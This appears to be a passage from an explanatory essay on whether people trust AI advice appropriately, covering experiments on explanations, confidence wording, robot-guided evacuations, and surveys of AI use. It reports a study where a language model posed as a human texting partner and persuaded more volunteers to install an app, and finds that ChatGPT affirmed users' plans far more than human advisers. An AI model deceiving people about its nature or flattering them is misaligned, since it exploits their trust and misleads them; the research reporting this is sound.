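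Ibrahim and colleagues measured models' errors, not whether anyone believed them. Suppose warmth training reduced the 80 per cent chatbot's accuracy to 73 per cent. Users who accept 90 per cent of right advice and 70 per cent of wrong advice would then get 74.9 per cent of answers correct, down from 80.4. If the chatbot's warmer manner also persuaded them to accept 97 per cent of right advice and 95 per cent of wrong advice, they would get only 72.9 per cent correct. Most of this drop comes from the chatbot's extra errors, and the rest comes from users' extra trust.

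### What helps people tell right from wrong advice

Developers often add explanations to an AI's advice to help people notice when it is wrong. But *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference between people's decisions with and without explanations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) points out that people tend to believe a long, plausible-sounding explanation without checking its reasoning.

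An overall score for appropriate reliance can rise simply because people accept more advice, as long as most of the advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but they increased people's willingness to follow advice by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong. In one comparison, people overrode 37.7 per cent of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, which was not a significant difference.

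An AI can tell people how sure it is. When Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", people's confidence in the answers closely followed the wording. The researchers used all three wordings for each question, regardless of the model's own confidence. To simulate an honest chatbot, they then kept only the ratings in which the wording matched that confidence. In this subset, people's estimates of the models' accuracy were closer to the truth, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

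This may underestimate the benefit. The wording participants saw matched the model's confidence only some of the time, so they had no chance to learn that it was informative. They might have learned to pay more attention to the wording if it had matched consistently.

However, honest wording did not improve people's answers to the multiple-choice questions. Most participants lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. Across these experiments, when they rejected its answer, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. Knowing that advice is doubtful helps only if a person has a better alternative to following it. Participants had to answer every question, whereas a tenant whose chatbot's answer is marked as uncertain can ask a lawyer before she pays the court fee.

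Liao and Sundar showed some participants a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, gave others a button they could click to check it, and made others click a button before continuing. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and they were less likely to accept the false claims. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked.

People who chose to click may already have been more suspicious, so the best evidence would come from the group that was required to click. The experiment included no true information, so it is also unclear how checking would affect trust in it. A tool that makes people doubt everything would also make them less likely to accept correct advice. A good test would mix true and false claims and report how often people accept each.

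Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which measures of this kind reduced overtrust. A designer could require users to spend time on the problem first, or show the AI's recommendation only when they ask for it. These measures suit people who could spot an error if they tried, so they would do less for Steyvers and colleagues' participants, who mostly did not know the answers.

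Feedback could help people who start with the wrong idea of an agent's reliability. Holbrook and colleagues' participants received none, and Schemmer and colleagues' participants received it only on two practice reviews, so neither group had much chance to learn. But in Jiang and colleagues' investment game, people learned to prefer the more generous bots when they could see which candidates were bots and what each candidate had decided to return.

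People can learn which advice to trust only if the agent's errors follow a pattern. If the tenant learns that her chatbot is usually wrong about recent changes to the law, she can check those answers and trust the rest, which widens the gap between how often she accepts right advice and how often she accepts wrong advice. If its errors are random, she can learn from feedback only how often the chatbot is right, and she does best to follow all of its advice or none.

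## Trust in emergencies, long conversations and everyday use

The people who judged hotel reviews or trivia answers in those experiments had little to lose by following bad advice. Other researchers have staged emergencies, run week-long conversations, or surveyed people about the AI they use at work. These studies are closer to ordinary life, but the researchers control less of what happens, so it is harder to tell why people acted as they did.

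### Following a faulty robot through smoke

The best-known staged emergency took place at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), participants followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. Half of the participants saw it perform badly on the way, for example by entering the wrong room and circling twice.

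The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit in red and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could instead have left by the doorway they had come in through, which had exit signs. All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it go wrong a few minutes earlier.

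Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* notes that people sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit in favour of the entrance they know, so the robot's guidance seems to have overcome a strong habit. In tests of other robot failures, some people followed the robot even after an experimenter had told them it was broken. Participants questioned it only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

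The dark room is the clearest evidence of overtrust because participants could see that the advice was bad, whereas the exit at the back was real. But only 16 of the 42 participants were in the extra tests, split among all of them. The main experiment was also too small to show that the robot's earlier errors made no difference. If those errors had deterred 15 per cent of people, there would still have been about a one in eight chance that all 13 participants who saw them would follow the robot.

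### Fear, politeness or a safe bet

Robinette and colleagues suggest that the robot became an authority figure for people under time pressure. *The Development of Overtrust* adds that danger may increase trust, partly because someone who follows a robot can shift responsibility onto it. In the researchers' earlier virtual studies, where nobody could be hurt, people did not follow a robot that had made mistakes.

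The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers also considered less worrying explanations. Participants may have known that they were not in real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the study. Most were of college age and may have trusted technology more than other people do. Anyone who guessed that the fire was staged could reasonably have assumed that the experimenters had arranged a safe way out. Following the robot would then have involved no risk, so it would not have been trusting behaviour.

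Either fear or a lack of it may therefore explain why participants followed the robot. Comparison with the virtual studies does not show which explanation is right, because someone at a computer feels neither the fear nor the same pressure to be polite. Participants may also have thought that a robot could be bad at finding meeting rooms and still know the way out. In Lee and See's terms, their trust would have been specific to one function, though they had no evidence that the robot performed that function well.

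### Later evacuations, staged and simulated

A larger staged emergency produced a similar result. In *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023) set off a smoke alarm during an experiment with 112 unsuspecting people, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95 per cent followed it. This is good evidence that people will follow a robot guide during an alarm. However, the figure combines individuals, groups and two kinds of robot guidance, and does not isolate people who had just seen the robot fail.

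Robots are less persuasive on a screen than in person. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual emergency in which a robot directed people to an exit on the right. Some participants had already seen the robot make a mistake, and some saw a crowd run to the left. The robot either led participants all the way to the exit or pointed them towards another robot further along.

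| What the participant had seen | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed robots that pointed the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| A mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, a crowd going left | 45% | 2% |
| A mistake and a crowd going left | Under 12% | 3% |

When the robot led the way and there was no crowd, a mistake by the robot lowered the share of people who followed it by 15 percentage points. When a crowd ran the other way, a mistake lowered that share by at least 33 points. People seem more likely to hold a robot's errors against it when other people offer an alternative, whereas the smoky hallway at Georgia Tech had only exit signs.

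Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated another emergency in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*. They found that people were more likely to follow a robot against the crowd if it explained itself, even when the explanation contained no useful information.

Wagner, who worked on both staged emergencies, reports mixed results from the physical experiments his laboratory used to check its simulations. He also cites another team's test, in which a physical robot persuaded only about 12 per cent of evacuees to follow it. So the very high rates come from one group of collaborators, and they may depend on the building, the robot and how the researchers staged the alarm.

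Realistic emergencies are hard to stage because participants know they are in an experiment, ethics boards limit how far researchers can frighten them, and word of a fake fire soon spreads on a university campus. Asking people afterwards is also unreliable, because Wagner's laboratory has found that participants' accounts of what they did often conflict with their recorded movements.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, designed a virtual-reality experiment to address the possibility that people follow a robot because they think they must. The robot first encourages participants to wander freely and tells them they can leave by any exit they see. In the next building it makes two navigation errors, and then a gunman attacks. The robot recommends hiding, and later tries to lead participants past nearby exits towards one close to the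 gunman. For comparison, some participants have a robot that switches off when the attack begins.

The equipment also records signs of arousal such as pupil dilation, which could help show whether frightened people follow more. Holbrook and colleagues report that participants take the simulated attack seriously and behave much as people did in staged emergencies, but their short description of the method does not include how many followed. They also say people have been especially likely to follow robots that look human. This seems inconsistent with their later drone experiments, in which a humanoid body made no difference.

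### A week of messages from a hidden language model

People may talk to the same chatbot for months, far longer than an evacuation lasts. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied a longer relationship as part of research on romance scams, in which criminals spend weeks winning a victim's trust before asking for money. Volunteers texted two partners over seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both were human, but one was a language model. An ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers told participants the truth at the end.

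In most of the games with machine partners, people knew or were told that they were playing with an AI, so their decisions reflected the label as well as the partner's conduct. Here both partners were labelled "human", so the comparison tests how human-like conduct alone affects trust. It cannot show how people would respond to the same messages from a chatbot that disclosed it was an AI. People who knew that GPT-4o was an AI did not send it more money when it behaved sociably.

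Participants trusted the language model more than the human partner overall (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and the feeling of connection. It was smaller and not statistically significant for reliability (p = 0.076), so participants seem to have given the model more moral trust than performance trust.

On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Of the 22 people who completed the study, about ten (46 per cent) did so for the language model and about four (18 per cent) for the human. With numbers this small, the difference would reach the conventional threshold for statistical significance on a standard test for paired choices only if everyone who installed the human's app had also installed the model's.

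The two requests also differed, since the human recommended a puzzle game and the model recommended a productivity app, which some people may have found more useful. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. Gressel and colleagues say the reasons were unrelated to the study, but those who stayed may have been the ones who enjoyed the conversations.

The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and did the messaging as part of their jobs. Participants sent most of their messages to the language model, and one described it as "a very good listener". Since the other partner really was human, the model may have earned more trust through steady attention than by seeming human. A company or a criminal could exploit this advantage cheaply, but designers can learn little from it about the value of a name or a face.

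Some participants had briefly suspected that the model was an AI. After the researchers revealed that one partner was a machine, 20 of the 22 participants identified it correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but a few people might also have kept their doubts to themselves, in which case the labels were not quite equal.

### More trust in the adviser, but the same donation

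In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 of real money and asked them to decide in advance how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Of the 572 people in the sample, about 150 served as the human advisers.

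Participants rated ChatGPT much more trustworthy than the human advisers (d = 0.92), and also more rational and more convincing. But average donations did not differ significantly between conditions. They were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

Only 64 per cent of those who talked to a person believed they were talking to one, even though the researchers had promised not to deceive anyone. Suspicion might have lowered the human advisers' ratings, but the main results were the same among those who believed their adviser was human. The experiment is less conclusive about donations. They were £4.60 lower with ChatGPT's advice than with no advice, but the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about £10 to a rise of about £1, so a moderate drop in generosity remains possible.

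The advice itself may explain why greater trust changed so little. When advisers suggested an amount, ChatGPT's suggestions averaged £36.70 and human advisers' averaged £35.90, so someone who trusted ChatGPT more had no reason to give a different sum. ChatGPT also affirmed the plans of the people it advised in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the decision itself, outside a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times.

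An adviser that endorses what someone already wants to do can earn a high rating without changing their decision. The donation is therefore a poor measure of trusting behaviour here, even though it involves real money. A better test would have human and AI advisers argue for the same amount, far from the participant's initial preference, and measure how far the participant moved towards it.

### When people follow advice they say they distrust

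The cross-cultural study of moral advice that Everett and colleagues cite found the opposite mismatch, with people reporting less trust in AI advisers but being influenced by them about equally. The two studies differ on which adviser people said they trusted more, but in both, the type of adviser made little difference to what people did.

The ratings may have measured different things. Participants in Maier and colleagues' study had just talked to an AI adviser that wrote 525 words on average, while the human advisers wrote about 65, so the participants may have been rewarding effort. People who rate AI as a moral adviser may instead be judging whether a machine should give moral advice at all.

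Behaviour may depend more on what advice says than on who gives it. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which advice that encouraged dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from a person or an AI. But they also cite work with economic games in which people preferred human advice, and it led to more generous behaviour than AI advice did.

Everett and colleagues point out that researchers often describe a change of judgement after advice as persuasion, not trust. This distinction could explain part of the puzzle. The tenant can accept a chatbot's argument without trusting the chatbot if she can assess the argument herself, but she has to trust it if it tells her what a statute says and she does not look it up. Experiments on moral advice would reveal more about trust if some participants received only a verdict and others also received the reasons.

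### What surveys can show

Surveys cover far more people than any of these experiments, and they ask about AI that people already use. In one of the largest, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Respondents in emerging economies reported more trust than those in advanced ones, and also more use and training:

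| | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|
| Trust AI systems | 39% | 57% |
| Accept the use of AI | 65% | 84% |
| Use AI regularly | 58% | 80% |
| Have had some training in AI | 32% | 50% |
| Say they can use AI effectively | 51% | 74% |

Using AI may lead people to trust it, or people who trust it may be more willing to use it. Other differences between the populations could also contribute, since younger, better-educated and richer respondents reported both more use and more trust. A single survey cannot separate these possibilities. Respondents also reported more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security and ethical use, which resembles the distinction between performance trust and moral trust.

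Across all the countries, 54 per cent of respondents were wary of trusting AI and 66 per cent used it regularly. These figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have been both. This need not be another mismatch between words and actions, because Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to questions about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Someone could be wary of software that rejects job applicants and still ask a chatbot for recipes every day.

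Surveys of this kind cannot show whether trust is calibrated, because they do not measure how reliable AI is at the tasks each person gives it. Suppose people in one country mostly ask chatbots to translate emails, which they do well, while people in another mostly ask about local law, which they often get wrong. The first group should trust chatbots more. A gap of 18 percentage points between two countries could mean that both are well calibrated, that one trusts too much, or that the other trusts too little.

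The answers about work bear a little more directly on whether people overtrust AI. Two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. This suggests some overtrust, but the answers don't show how often people used AI, how serious the mistakes were or how many they would have made without it. Whether it is reasonable to skip the check also depends on the stakes, which are much higher for a dose of medicine than for a list of possible meeting titles.

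Employees may also miss some mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people who received no feedback sided with an AI that was always wrong 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for one that was always right. Someone without feedback would report few errors on a questionnaire, however many she had made.

### What records of use could add

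Chatbot companies have records of what people ask, which do not depend on users' memory or honesty. Jones and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of ChatGPT use in which most messages were requests for information or practical guidance, and 30 per cent related to paid work. This is evidence that people consult chatbots about things that matter to them, but it does not show that they take the advice, because they may ask out of curiosity or compare the answer with other sources.

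To study whether users' trust is well calibrated, researchers would need to know whether each answer was right and whether the user acted on it. Programming may be the easiest place to start, because a company could record whether a programmer kept AI-suggested code and whether that code later passed its tests. Advice that people act on offline is harder to follow up. If a tenant asked a chatbot for legal advice, the record would end with the chatbot's answer, and researchers would have to ask her whether she went to court and what the judge decided.
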